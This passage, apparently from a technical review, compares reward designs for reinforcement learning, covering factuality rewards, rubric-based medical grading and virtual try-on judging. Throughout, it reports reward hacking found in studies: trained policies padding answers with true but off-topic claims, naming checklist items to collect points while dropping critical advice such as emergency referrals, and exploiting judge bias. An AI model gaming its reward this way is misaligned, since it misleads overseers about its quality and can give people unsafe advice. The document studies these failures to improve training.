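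This is close to a comparison of explicit and implicit rewards on language, since the workers who gave overall preferences also looked for errors but did not mark them. However, the policy trained on marked errors also received rewards for individual sentences. This added information about where the errors were may explain the improvement, as it seemed to in translation.

### Precision, detail and relevance

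Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, replaced the human annotations with VeriScore. They first had to cut its running time from about two minutes per answer to under five seconds, so that it could keep up with training. For an answer with T claims, F of them supported, their reward is

R = F / (T + 1) + λ · log(1 + F) + μ · W

where W is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. The first term is almost the same as precision, the second pays for detail, and the third is meant to keep the answer relevant and helpful. Answers in the wrong format get −1.

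The formula adds 1 to T to avoid dividing by zero, but this also changes the scores of answers A and B. A now gets 18/21, or about 0.86, and B gets 4/5, or 0.80. A's advantage is slim, since a short answer with six claims, all true, would tie with it, and one with seven would beat it.

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Dr. GRPO, using four responses per prompt. The table gives averages over six sets of test questions. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

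| Reward | λ | μ | Precision | Supported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | – | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, more weight on detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

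Training on precision alone did not make the answers less detailed. Instead, the policy seems to have raised its score by adding true statements that had less to do with the question. When asked who Leon Wildes is, a model in an early experiment replied that he is an immigration attorney, then listed correct facts about immigration law. Rewarding detail made this worse, and rewarding relevance mostly fixed it. The main model's reward therefore uses precision and relevance, with no bonus for detail.

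Amatya and colleagues got much smaller gains when they repeated the training. Precision rose by 1.1 points on biographies and 2.8 points on a set of general factual questions. They used only 11% of the original number of training steps and updated a small add-on to the model instead of all its weights, so their results are weak evidence about the full method. More worryingly, they found that the reward tended to rise with the number of true but off-topic claims in a biography, even with the relevance term. About 36% of the trained model's biographies contained such claims, although the rate was similar for other methods that produce long answers.

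### One verdict for the whole answer

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, went back to the all-or-nothing rule. Their verifier, Qwen3-32B, checks the whole answer against passages from web pages saved in advance. The reward is 1 if it finds no contradiction and 0 otherwise. They call this a binary retrieval-augmented reward. Again using GRPO, they compared it with VeriScore and with a judge's rating of general quality from 0 to 10. These are the results for Qwen3-8B.

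| Training reward | False claims in long answers | Wrong short answers | AlpacaEval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 |
| General quality | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0 |
| VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 |
| Binary | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 |

The binary reward did best on both measures of factuality and only slightly lowered the general helpfulness score. With the smaller Qwen3-4B, its lead over VeriScore on long answers was wider, with 37.7% false claims against 46.9%. Using the general quality score as the reward made long answers slightly less accurate.

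The binary reward favours short answers, and the policy's answers got shorter. On biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims only fell from 8.8 to 8.6, so the policy cut mostly false ones. On one set of short questions, the policy learned to abstain 55% of the time, but it was as accurate as before when the prompt required a guess.

Chen, Asai and colleagues attribute this to the penalty for drifting from the original model. The smallest change that earns the reward is to keep what the model gets right and drop the rest or admit uncertainty about it. When they weakened the penalty, the policy wrote very short, uninformative answers. They also stopped training if any test of general ability fell by more than 10%, which would have limited the damage.

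They give several reasons why a single verdict may resist noise and hacking. Judging the whole answer avoids having to split it up. Looking for contradictions means a true claim isn't penalized if the search finds no evidence about it. Because there is no partial credit, a change of style that might slightly raise a continuous score doesn't raise the reward unless it changes the verdict.

The researchers tested three variants to find out which of these features mattered, and all three reduced answer quality. Turning VeriScore into a yes-or-no reward left it sensitive to style. Rewarding the share of claims without a contradiction led the policy to write true but less relevant statements. Having the same verifier rate factuality from 0 to 10, which is an implicit reward, let the policy exploit the verifier's bias towards certain styles. The full method seems to need both to read the whole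 answer and to give it a single verdict.

The earlier toy calculation shows how a single verdict could reduce noise. Its four equally bad responses got different error counts in 95% of groups. With an all-or-nothing rule, all four would fail, and so tie, in 90% of groups. But the rule also removes real differences from the score, such as one error against ten.

False alarms are a bigger danger for this kind of reward. If a verifier wrongly flags 5% of true claims, independently of each other, a flawless answer fails 64% of the time when it has 20 claims and 19% of the time when it has 4. VeriScore's rejections were wrong often enough that a verifier that required support for every claim could easily make this many mistakes, so it is probably important to check only for contradictions.

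The comparison with VeriScore may also make the binary reward look better than it is. Chen, Asai and colleagues describe their VeriScore reward without a relevance term, and *Learning to Reason for Factuality* had already shown that leaving this term out makes answers less helpful. The fall in the AlpacaEval score from 54.7 to 42.2 could therefore come from the missing term rather than from counting claims.

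### Mixed results in 2026

A later comparison supports this suspicion. In *Only Say What You Know*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained four models with each reward. Their version of the claim-counting reward included terms for detail and relevance. They scored the models on a combination of precision and the number of supported claims, averaged over five question sets.

| Model | Original | Claim-counting reward | Binary reward |
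|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.6 | 59.9 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.6 | 65.2 | 65.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.5 | 69.2 | 68.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.5 | 68.0 | 68.1 |

The two rewards were never more than 0.7 points apart, and neither improved the smaller Qwen models much. If the binary reward had removed false claims and kept the true ones, as Chen, Asai and colleagues reported, the score should have risen clearly, but for Qwen3-8B on biographies it rose only from 39.9 to 40.1. Differences in the training setup could explain some of the failure to reproduce the large improvement.

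Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, found a more serious problem with an all-or-nothing reward, which is 1 only if the judge finds no unsupported or contradicted sentence. With Qwen3-4B, the share of fully supported answers rose from 21% to 41%, but the average number of factual sentences fell from 16.0 to 11.7. The answers also covered fewer of the points on a checklist written for each question. The model's win rate in creative writing, which the training did not target, fell from 20.8% to 10.8%. With an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, the average number of factual sentences fell from 19.4 to 8.6. In early runs, this model's answers had shrunk so quickly that the researchers added a penalty for very short ones.

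The two rewards differ, so this result doesn't directly refute Chen, Asai and colleagues. A sentence with no evidence either way fails under Wang, Yang and colleagues' rule for questions that come with a document, but passes if the verifier checks only for contradictions. Wang, Yang and colleagues also list no penalty for drifting from the original model among their training settings. Still, their result suggests that an all-or-nothing reward is safe only with a lenient verifier, a strong drift penalty or both.

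*Think Through Uncertainty* (Liu and Wang, 2026) also counts claims but uses a different formula. It gives each claim 1 point if it is true and 0 if it is false, then subtracts 0.6 per claim. A true claim therefore adds 0.4 and a false one subtracts 0.6, which is equivalent to k = 1.5. Answer A would get 6 points and answer B 1.6. Without the subtraction, false claims would not lower the score and the policy could keep adding guesses. An answer that is off topic or has claims too vague to check gets −1.

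Their finished model reached 65.9% accuracy on biographies, compared with 47.1% for a model trained with the *Learning to Reason for Factuality* reward. The stage that used the counting reward added only 1.2 percentage points, since the model had already reached 64.7% after the researchers trained it to state how confident it was in each claim.

*Baichuan-M3* (2026), which describes a medical model, calls a plain penalty on the share of false claims naive. Its own penalty gives more weight to claims central to the response, and the strength of the penalty depends on how well the response does the medical task. None of these formulas includes a list of what the answer should have contained. *Beyond Precision* (2026) builds such a list for evaluation by extracting reference facts from retrieved documents, then measures how many of them an answer covers.

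Wang, Yang and colleagues built a similar idea into the reward, with a weight of 0.5 for full support, 0.4 for coverage of the checklist and 0.1 for beating the original model's answer. An answer with one unsupported sentence can therefore still earn half the reward. Qwen3-4B's answers grew to an average of 24.9 factual sentences, and 27% of the answers were fully supported, which is less than with the all-or-nothing reward but more than before training. The DeepSeek model also produced fully supported answers more often than before training, and covered more of the checklist. When Qwen3-4B was rewarded for coverage alone, it wrote 36.0 factual sentences per answer, and fewer than 10% of its answers were fully supported.

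## Checklist grading: adding up verdicts or asking for one score

When each question has its own checklist, or rubric, a judge can count missing information as an error. The judge may have to check 7 to 30 criteria per answer, but training needs a single reward for each.

### Two rewards from one rubric

Gunjal and colleagues call the two ways of getting that reward explicit and implicit aggregation. In the explicit version, the judge decides separately whether the response meets each criterion, and a formula takes the weighted share:

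r = (w₁c₁ + … + w_k c_k) / (w₁ + … + w_k)

Here k is the number of criteria, wⱼ is the weight of criterion j, and cⱼ is 1 if the response meets it and 0 if not. In the implicit version,

r = f(x, y, d₁, …, d_k)

where x is the prompt, y is the response, d₁ to d_k are the criteria with their importance labels, and f is the judge itself. The judge reads everything and returns a whole number from 1 to 10, which a program rescales to between 0 and 1.

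A language model writes the rubrics and labels each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall, meaning an error to avoid. The explicit formula gives these categories weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. Dividing by the total weight makes scores from long and short rubrics comparable but has no effect on GRPO's advantages, because every response in a group has the same rubric.

One of their medical questions asks how much sodium bicarbonate a 65-kilogram man with dangerously acidic blood should get in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but the reference answer recommends starting with about 150 because correcting the acidity too fast is risky. The table applies the category weights to two invented answers. The long one works through the formula and warns about overcorrection, but still recommends all 780 mEq. The short one just recommends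 150 mEq and explains why.

| Criterion | Weight | Long, unsafe answer | Short, safe answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula | 1.0 | yes | no |
| Recommends about 150 mEq | 1.0 | no | yes |
| Explains why the first dose is partial | 0.7 | no | yes |
| Shows the calculation, then adjusts the dose | 0.7 | no | no |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 0.7 | yes | no |
| Notes that the acidosis is severe | 0.3 | yes | no |
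| Avoids the pitfall of giving the full dose without mentioning the risk | 0.9 | yes | yes |
| **Reward** | | **0.55** | **0.49** |

The unsafe answer scores higher. An implicit judge with the same rubric could give it 2 out of 10 because of the dose, but nothing requires the judge to.

Pitfall criteria are easy to get backwards. Gunjal and colleagues say they phrase pitfalls positively, as in "The response avoids misinformation", so that avoiding the error earns the 0.9. But their instructions tell the rubric writer to begin pitfalls with "Does not mention" or "Recommends" and to give them a weight of −1 or −2. If the formula gave such a criterion a weight of +0.9, the policy would earn points for making the mistake. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2026) addressed a related problem in *ConRub-Med* when building rubrics for a medical model. Their auditing model rewrites or removes criteria that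 reward a response for leaving something out, such as "The response does not mention antibiotics", but keeps those that require it to state that a drug is unsafe for the patient.

### What the rubric adds

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B for 300 steps, using GPT-4o-mini to judge 16 responses per prompt. The training data had about 20,000 medical questions and about 20,000 science questions, with an average of 7.5 criteria per question. They tested the medical models on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations with physician-written criteria, and the science models on GPQA-Diamond, which consists of difficult multiple-choice questions.

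The implicit reward gave the best results overall. Compared with training on a general quality rating, it raised scores by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, in relative terms. The explicit reward also improved on the original model, but Gunjal and colleagues describe its fixed weights as potentially brittle. Applying the same four generic criteria to every question, such as being concise and containing no factual errors, worked less well than using criteria written for each question. These experiments compare explicit and implicit rewards on language, but the judge only checks a list it is given. The judge in the try-on image comparison, which uses rubrics as a baseline, has to find the errors itself.

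A second experiment looked at where the benefit comes from. Gunjal and colleagues trained on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others.

| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| General rating, no rubric | 23.9% |
| Rating by comparison with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Implicit, rubric written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Implicit, physician-written rubric | 34.8% |
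| Implicit, rubric written with a reference answer | 35.9% |

A rubric added 8.1 points even when the model that wrote it had no reference answer, and giving that model one added another 3.9. But showing the judge a reference answer and no rubric worked almost as well as the rubric written without a reference. The judge seems to benefit from any description of what a good answer contains. This table doesn't include an explicit reward, so it doesn't help decide between adding up verdicts and asking for one score.

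The finer details of the rubric mattered less. The full rubric scored 37.2%, compared with 34.9% using only the essential criteria and 38.8% without the importance labels. Leaving out the pitfalls made no difference. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that a model struggles to predict which mistakes a policy will make, so the pitfalls it writes are too vague to penalize much. The previous table lists 35.9% for what appears to be the same full-rubric setup, so gaps of a point or two may be noise.

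The benefit of a rubric also varied with the judge. With Qwen-7B-Instruct, a rubric raised the trained policy's score on medical questions from 22.0% to 26.7%, but with the 14-billion-parameter version, the score rose only from 24.9% to 25.0%.

### Higher scores, worse advice

HealthBench also adds up weighted criteria, so a policy that has learned to exploit a weighted sum may score well on it. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) used a second measure to check for this. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical prompts with around 30 criteria each, using GRPO with eight responses per prompt. They then scored the trained models on coverage, which is the ordinary HealthBench score, and on appropriateness. Appropriateness uses a separate set of criteria that physicians agreed on, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly.

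The researchers kept the wording of the criteria fixed and changed how the reward combined them. "Grouped" means a response earns the points for a group of criteria only if it meets every criterion in the group. ProRubric, their own method, also rewrites each group as a short description. The table gives averages over three training runs, except for the untrained model.

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage | Average length in characters |
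|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| One overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| Grouped, original wording | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| Grouped and rewritten (ProRubric) | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |

The weighted sum raised coverage by 5.5 points and cut appropriateness by more than half. For the test prompt "My baby has a fever," the policy trained on the weighted sum wrote 10,890 characters and met neither of the two physician criteria, one of which is that an emergency referral should not be too wordy to notice. The ProRubric policy wrote 5,277 characters and met both.

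Asking for one overall score worked as well as ProRubric and required no rewriting. The result held for Qwen3-8B, where appropriateness was 47.6 with one overall score, 45.8 with ProRubric and 29.5 with a weighted sum. But all of these rewards left the policy scoring below the untrained model. Training the 4-billion-parameter model to imitate the example answers supplied with the same collection of rubrics raised its appropriateness to 66.3, but lowered its scores on two multiple-choice tests, one in medicine and one in science.

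A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, gave the appropriateness scores rather than doctors. Its agreement with physicians' labels on these criteria was 0.62, compared with 0.65 for the average physician, so it is a reasonable substitute. But the size of the drop depends on the judge. It was 28 points with DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 8 with Doubao-lite, which is from the same model family as the training judge. A third judge, GPT-5.6-luna, gave every model lower scores but also ranked the weighted sum last among these rewards.

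### Buying back the points

The researchers blame compensation, where a response makes up for missing a critical criterion by meeting several easy ones. In a weighted sum, each criterion the response meets adds its full weight, however easy it is to meet and whatever else the response gets wrong. A reminder to drink water, which the policy can already write, can add as much to the score as the decision to send someone to hospital.

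They could see this incentive before training. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measured how much each reward changed, as a percentage of the maximum.

| Edit | Weighted sum | One overall score | Grouped, original wording | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name a checklist item without discussing it | +7.3 | +1.4 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Add a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −4.5 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
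| Delete the key recommendation | −0.9 | −1.2 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase | +1.1 | +1.0 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

A paraphrase shouldn't change the reward, so changes of about one point are probably noise. Under the weighted sum, a policy could delete its most important advice, name one extra item and earn a much higher reward. The other rewards mostly remove the bonus for naming items. None of them penalizes the missing advice much, which may be one reason they only partly repair the policy.

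Grouping criteria changes which improvements raise the expected reward most. Suppose three equally weighted criteria make up 30% of the total, and the policy meets two easy ones 90% of the time and the critical one 20% of the time, independently. With a weighted sum, raising any of these rates by ten percentage points adds 0.010 to the expected reward. If the policy earns the 30% only by meeting all three criteria, the same improvement adds 0.024 for the critical criterion (0.3 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1), which is 4.5 times the 0.005 it adds for an easy one (0.3 × 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.1) before rounding.

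ProRubric also gives every group a failure clause, which describes something that cancels all the group's points. For a question about neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, a language model sorted 32 criteria into four groups: recognizing an emergency (59 points), possible causes (118), expected tests (36) and clear communication (20). The first group fails if the answer presents the situation as not urgent. A pitfall in a weighted sum subtracts a fixed number of points, which the policy can earn back elsewhere, but an answer that triggers a failure clause can't make up for it by meeting other criteria in the group.

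Grouping makes compensation harder, but points from other groups can still make up for a failure. An answer to the car accident question that fails to recognize the emergency can earn the remaining 174 of the 233 points, a score of about 0.75. The failure clauses had little effect on the trained policy. Without them, appropriateness was 34.5 instead of 36.8, a gap about as large as the usual variation between training runs.

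The all-or-nothing rule does not seem essential either. Allowing partial credit for each rewritten group gave 36.3. Merging the whole checklist into one rewritten description with a single yes-or-no verdict gave 36.9, but about two thirds of the groups sampled for training then had identical rewards, so the policy had less to learn from and coverage was slightly lower. Under these alternatives, no small criterion earns points on its own.

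### Science and writing

The damage was much milder outside medicine. To compare subjects, the researchers used four general questions, including whether the response addresses the main request first and leaves out unhelpful material.

| Subject | Untrained score | Change with weighted sum | Change with ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 50.0 | −28.9 | −15.6 |
| Science | 52.2 | −11.2 | −3.7 |
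| Dialogue | 45.6 | −7.1 | −0.3 |
| Writing | 38.9 | +16.0 | +24.3 |

In dialogue, as in medicine, replacing the weighted sum with one overall score recovered most of the points that ProRubric recovered. In science, ProRubric recovered 7.5 points on average, while the single score recovered only 0.5 to 3.2, depending on the run. Grouping the criteria in their original wording recovered 2.6 points in the one run the researchers compared.

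This is probably because science criteria are harder to satisfy superficially. Many medical criteria only require the answer to mention something, whereas a science criterion may require the derivation of a threshold energy. Naming an item left the science reward unchanged in 195 of 300 cases. The policy could still raise its reward by adding correct but unrequested material, so its answers became longer and less focused. According to the researchers, checking several demanding criteria at once overloads the judge, and a rewritten description makes the task easier.

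It is unclear whether the science answers got worse. Without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the trained policy's answer in 262 of 300 pairs, apparently because it was more complete, but GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model's answer in about 90% of the pairs where its preference was consistent. The science rubrics, which came from Gunjal and colleagues, also have about 7.5 criteria, against 27 to 32 in the other subjects, so the experiment can't separate the effect of subject from the effect of rubric length. For the same reason, the collapse in medicine may not fully carry over to Gunjal and colleagues' medical rubrics, which are as short as their science ones.

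The researchers are not sure why writing improved. They suggest that the policy may work its extra material into the text instead of adding it at the end.

### How much length costs

Length alone explains little of the drop in appropriateness. All of the trained medical policies wrote far more than the untrained model, but when the researchers halved the maximum length for the weighted-sum policy, its answers became 42% shorter and appropriateness rose only from 26.0 to 27.1.

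A moderate penalty for drifting from the original model shortened the ProRubric policy's answers to about 4,900 characters, and the policy scored 48.0 for appropriateness and 30.5 for coverage. Under the same penalty, the weighted-sum policy scored only 27.9 and 27.7, and its answers did not get shorter. When the penalty was four times as strong, both policies stayed close to the untrained model and learned little. A drift penalty also seemed to protect the all-or-nothing factuality reward, so it may work best when the reward is harder to exploit.

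KMed-31B, a medical model from November 2026, shows how much the choice of reward can affect length at a larger scale. Its developers trained two versions of the same 31-billion-parameter model for 200 steps each, one with an explicit reward and the other with an implicit one. They tested both on HealthBench Hard, a difficult subset of 1,000 conversations, and on HealthBench Professional, which uses requests from clinicians.

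| Test | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Hard | 56.19 | 50.50 |
| HealthBench Hard, adjusted for length | 3.82 | 31.94 |
| HealthBench Professional | 68.30 | 64.07 |
| HealthBench Professional, adjusted for length | 44.57 | 53.45 |

The policy trained with the explicit reward has higher ordinary scores than the implicit policy but much lower adjusted scores. By the end of training, it met 89.6% of the positive criteria in its training rubrics, compared with 72.9% for the implicit policy, but its answers were about twice as long. This may be because a judge giving one overall score stops raising it once the answer is good enough, while a sum adds points for every further criterion met. The developers chose the implicit reward for the finished model.

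The adjustment for HealthBench Hard subtracts 7.84 points for every 1,000 characters beyond 2,000. The deductions imply that the explicit policy's answers averaged about 8,700 characters and the implicit policy's about 4,400. The explicit policy leads by 5.69 points before the adjustment, so it would stay ahead only if the penalty were less than about 1.3 points per 1,000 characters. On HealthBench Professional, that threshold is roughly 1 point, and the official penalty is 2.94. The implicit policy would therefore still rank higher under a much milder penalty than either test uses, though this ranking seems to be based on a single training run for each reward.

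### Missing criteria

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, had earlier found a similar reversal but explained it differently. They compared a medical policy with the model it started from, using GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 as judges. Given the rubric, the judges preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts, but without it they preferred the original model on 78.4%. The policy had trained with a strong judge, so mistakes in applying the rubric were unlikely to be the main cause. Mahmoud and colleagues concluded that the rubrics left out important ways an answer can fail, so even a perfect judge would have rewarded the wrong things.

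*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* challenges this explanation, since changing the aggregation helped while the criteria stayed the same. But the criteria and the aggregation could both have contributed. The weighted sum lost 28.1 points of appropriateness. Grouping the original criteria recovered 8.9 of those points and using one overall score recovered 10.7, so more than 60% of the loss remained in each case.

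One overall score also reflects more than aggregation, because a judge that rates the whole answer can apply standards that the rubric's writer forgot. In the editing experiment, the overall score fell by 4.5 points when the researchers added a needless high-risk test, even though no criterion prohibited one. Grouping the criteria in their original wording isolates the effect of aggregation better because it gives the judge less freedom to apply other standards.

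Another experiment in the same paper provides the strongest support for Mahmoud and colleagues. The researchers added one criterion to every checklist, which required the response to answer the question, stay within its scope and suit the person asking. Appropriateness rose from 26.0 to 34.2 with the weighted sum, from 36.7 to 44.1 with one overall score, and from 36.8 to 43.1 with ProRubric. The extra criterion therefore helped the weighted sum almost as much as grouping did, though the gain is partly to be expected because the criterion closely resembles what the test measures. The best results came from fixing both problems, but even those were about 10 points below the untrained model.

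Judge errors can add to the damage. *Rubric Dropout* (2026), which also uses a weighted sum, tracks the share of criteria that the training judge accepts but a stronger judge from another model family rejects. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a similar share rose from 27.5% before training on the weighted sum to about 45% afterward. The policy had learned to write answers that seemed to meet more criteria than they did, at least to judges like the one it trained with. *Rubric Dropout* tries to limit this by leaving out criteria at random during training, so the policy can't tailor its answers to a fixed list.

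### Wrong is worse than missing

A yes-or-no verdict also doesn't distinguish missing information from wrong information. An answer that omits the right dose and one that gives a dangerous dose both get 0, so guessing carries no penalty. Zhu and colleagues have the judge choose between correct (+1), missing (0) and wrong (−1), and average the scores over all criteria to get the reward. As with "true claims minus false claims", an attempt raises the expected reward only if it is more than 50% likely to be right. Unlike that reward, this one uses a rubric that fixes in advance which points count, so true but irrelevant statements don't increase it.

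To build the rubrics, GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each proposed 20 to 30 criteria per question. Another model kept only the criteria that all three had proposed, up to ten. Each rubric also included two general criteria, factual correctness and appropriateness, and all criteria had equal weight. The judge was Qwen3-32B, and the policy, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, wrote eight responses per prompt.

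| Training | HealthBench Hard | Average of six medical tests | Instruction-following (IFEval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 6.3 | 46.0 | 87.3 |
| Yes-or-no verdicts | 32.7 | 49.3 | 45.3 |
| Correct, missing or wrong | 36.4 | 51.5 | 44.4 |
| The same, with tie-breaking | 39.0 | 51.8 | 74.7 |

Penalizing wrong content improved the medical results and shortened the answers, from about 5,200 tokens late in training to 4,700. Zhu and colleagues think the yes-or-no reward encouraged the policy to mention as much as possible, true or not. They point out that this policy had the higher training reward but the lower medical average. The difference in training reward means little, because a reward that deducts points for errors will be lower for the same answers, so the shorter answers are better evidence for their explanation.

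### Breaking ties

The table's last row addresses groups in which all eight responses have the same reward. These groups provide no training signal in GRPO. As the policy improved, they rose from 2.8% of groups in the first pass through the data to 7.7% in the third. Most of the ties were at the maximum reward.

Zhu and colleagues split each tied group into four random pairs and ask the judge twice which response in each pair is better, swapping the order of the responses the second time. If the same response wins both times, it gets an advantage of +1 and the other gets −1. Otherwise both stay at zero. The rewards don't change, and groups without an exact tie go through GRPO as usual.

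In one tied pair, both responses calculated a radiation dose rate, and the judge marked both as meeting all seven criteria, including one that required a final value of 2.14 millirem per hour. However, one response had then multiplied by 3,600 and reported 7,690. The judge had misapplied a sound criterion. When asked to compare the two responses, the same judge model picked the correct one regardless of which was shown first.

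The judge called 2,923 of the 3,388 pairs equal, and in 314 its verdict changed with the order of the responses. Only 120 pairs produced a usable preference, and the longer response won half of them. These pairs came from 90 groups, or 0.6% of all groups in training.

It is surprising that so few groups could raise the instruction-following score by 30 points, from 44.4 to 74.7. The gap also appeared at several earlier checkpoints, so it isn't specific to the final one. But Zhu and colleagues trained each version only once, so some of the gap could come from chance variation between runs. The effect on medical answers averaged only 0.3 points.

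Tie-breaking also doesn't address near-ties, so one mistaken verdict among eight equally good responses can still produce a large negative advantage. Zhu and colleagues note that extending their method to near-ties would require deciding which reward gaps are meaningful, which is also a problem in calibrating criterion scores.

### The case for a sum

A weighted sum keeps a record of the verdict on each criterion, unlike a single overall score. If a policy starts writing worse answers, a developer can check which criteria its answers have started or stopped meeting, find a badly worded one and recalculate old rewards without it. Gunjal and colleagues consider the weighted sum easier to interpret but harder to tune, and leave the choice to developers.

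Adjusting the weights has limited value. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tripled the weights of critical medical criteria, set those of formatting and duplicate criteria to zero, and deducted points for needless tests. Appropriateness was 25.3, no better than the 26.0 under the original weights. Higher weights make the critical criteria worth more, but the easy ones still earn points independently, and there are many more of them.

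A developer can avoid this without giving up written verdicts. ProRubric matched the implicit reward in medicine, and it is still an explicit reward because a fixed formula combines the judge's verdict on each group. The evidence therefore counts more against adding up many small verdicts than against writing verdicts down. Adding up small verdicts is even the right approach for some tasks. On ResearchQA, where a good answer covers as much of the research literature as possible, the weighted sum scored 62.9 and ProRubric 61.1, because ProRubric's answers tended to summarize the main methods and leave out the rarer ones.

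## Virtual try-on: the direct test of listed against unlisted errors

Without a rubric listing what to check, a judge has to find the errors itself. Ikezogwo and colleagues tested whether an explicit or an implicit reward makes better use of the errors the judge finds. This is the only direct test of explicit against implicit error counting, and it used images, so the results may not carry over to language.

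### A task with no ideal answer

Virtual try-on shows a shopper how a garment would look on them. The policy receives a photo of a person, a picture of a garment, the person's pose, and a mask marking the part of the photo to repaint. It generates a photo of the same person wearing the garment.

Many different images would be acceptable, since the fabric's drape, folds and shadows can vary. But a small mistake, such as a sleeve that ends at the elbow instead of the wrist, can make the image useless to a shopper. Ikezogwo and colleagues call this the reference-free setting and give three conditions for it: many outputs are acceptable, a good output is one without errors, and a judge can find and name the errors. "Reference-free" here means that there is no picture of the correct result, which is slightly confusing because the garment picture is itself called the reference image.

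They argue that rubrics suit this setting badly because a rubric based on one good image would penalize other good images, and one written without a reference image would be too generic. In medicine, however, a rubric written without a reference answer improved the policy a lot.

The judge looks for errors along five axes:

- garment transfer, which covers placement, proportions, neckline, and the length of sleeves and hems
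- attribute preservation, which covers colour, pattern and texture
- realism, which covers how the fabric hangs and whether its edges look natural
- lighting, which should match the original photo
- source integrity, meaning that the face, hair and background stay the same

### Four rewards from one judge

Ikezogwo and colleagues trained a separate policy on each of four rewards, with GPT-5-mini as the judge every time.

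The **direct score** is a rating of overall quality from 0 to 1. The judge first rates each of the five axes, then gives an overall score that is roughly their mean, or lower if something has gone badly wrong. Only the overall score is used in the reward. The prompt names the axes and many typical faults, so it is much more specific than a request for a general rating.

For the **rubric reward**, the judge writes 18 to 30 criteria for each pair of person and garment, then decides whether an image meets each one. Essential criteria are worth 5 points, important ones 3 or 4, and optional ones 1 or 2. Each pitfall in the image costs 2 to 5 points. The reward is

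R = (points for criteria met − points for pitfalls) / (total points for criteria)

with anything below 0 raised to 0.

For **explicit error counting**, the judge returns only a list. Each entry has a short label, an axis and a weight between 0 and 1. A missing part of the garment should have a weight near 1 and a tiny flaw a weight near 0. According to the main text, the score for axis a is

Rₐ = g(w₁ + … + wₙ)

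where w₁ to wₙ are the weights of the n errors on that axis and g is a function that falls as the total rises.

For **implicit error counting**, the prompt tells the judge to count errors by axis and severity but not to return the counts. The judge converts them into a score from 0 to 1 for each axis, and the reward is the mean:

R = (R₁ + R₂ + R₃ + R₄ + R₅) / 5

The judge decides how much each error lowers the score. A catastrophic error, such as the wrong type of garment or a changed identity, should push the score towards zero. The judge also writes a short list of error labels, which isn't used in the reward. The prompt asks for an overall reward too, which the judge may set below the mean. It is unclear whether training used this number or the mean.

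The explicit and implicit prompts share the same axes and much of the same wording, but they differ in more than the error list. The implicit prompt explains what each range of scores means. For example, 0.5 to 0.79 is for images that have clear errors but are still usable. The explicit prompt has no such guidance, which could account for some of the difference in results.

### Training and results

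The starting policy was a 12-billion-parameter image model that the researchers had fine-tuned on try-on photos. This type of model starts from random noise and removes it in a series of steps, 30 here. GRPO adjusts these steps much as it adjusts the choice of each token when a model generates text.

The training pairs were deliberately hard, with garments that differ from what the person is wearing, such as a long-sleeved top for someone in short sleeves. The policy generated 12 images per pair, and training used the four with the highest rewards and the four with the lowest. This increases the spread of rewards, but it also tends to select the judge's largest mistakes. If the judge gives a bad image a perfect reward, training will almost certainly use it as one of the four highest-reward images.

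GPT-5 evaluated each policy after 60 training steps on 350 pairs with flat garment pictures and 350 with non-flat ones. Flat pictures show the garment laid out on a plain background, and non-flat pictures show it on another person. The main measure is a weighted error count, with 5 points for a major error and 1 for a minor one, so lower scores are better. The judge reuses error labels across images for this measure, but not for the explicit reward.

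| Training reward | Flat | Non-flat |
|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 6.02 | 5.49 |
| Direct score | 5.37 | 5.28 |
| Rubric | 5.60 | 5.53 |
| Explicit error counting | 6.03 | 5.72 |
| Implicit error counting | 5.31 | 5.20 |

Explicit counting did not improve results on flat pictures and worsened them on non-flat ones. Implicit counting did best on both, narrowly ahead of the direct score. The rubric reward helped only on flat pictures. Even when GPT-5 scored the images with rubrics, the policy trained on rubrics did worse than those trained on the direct score and on implicit counting.

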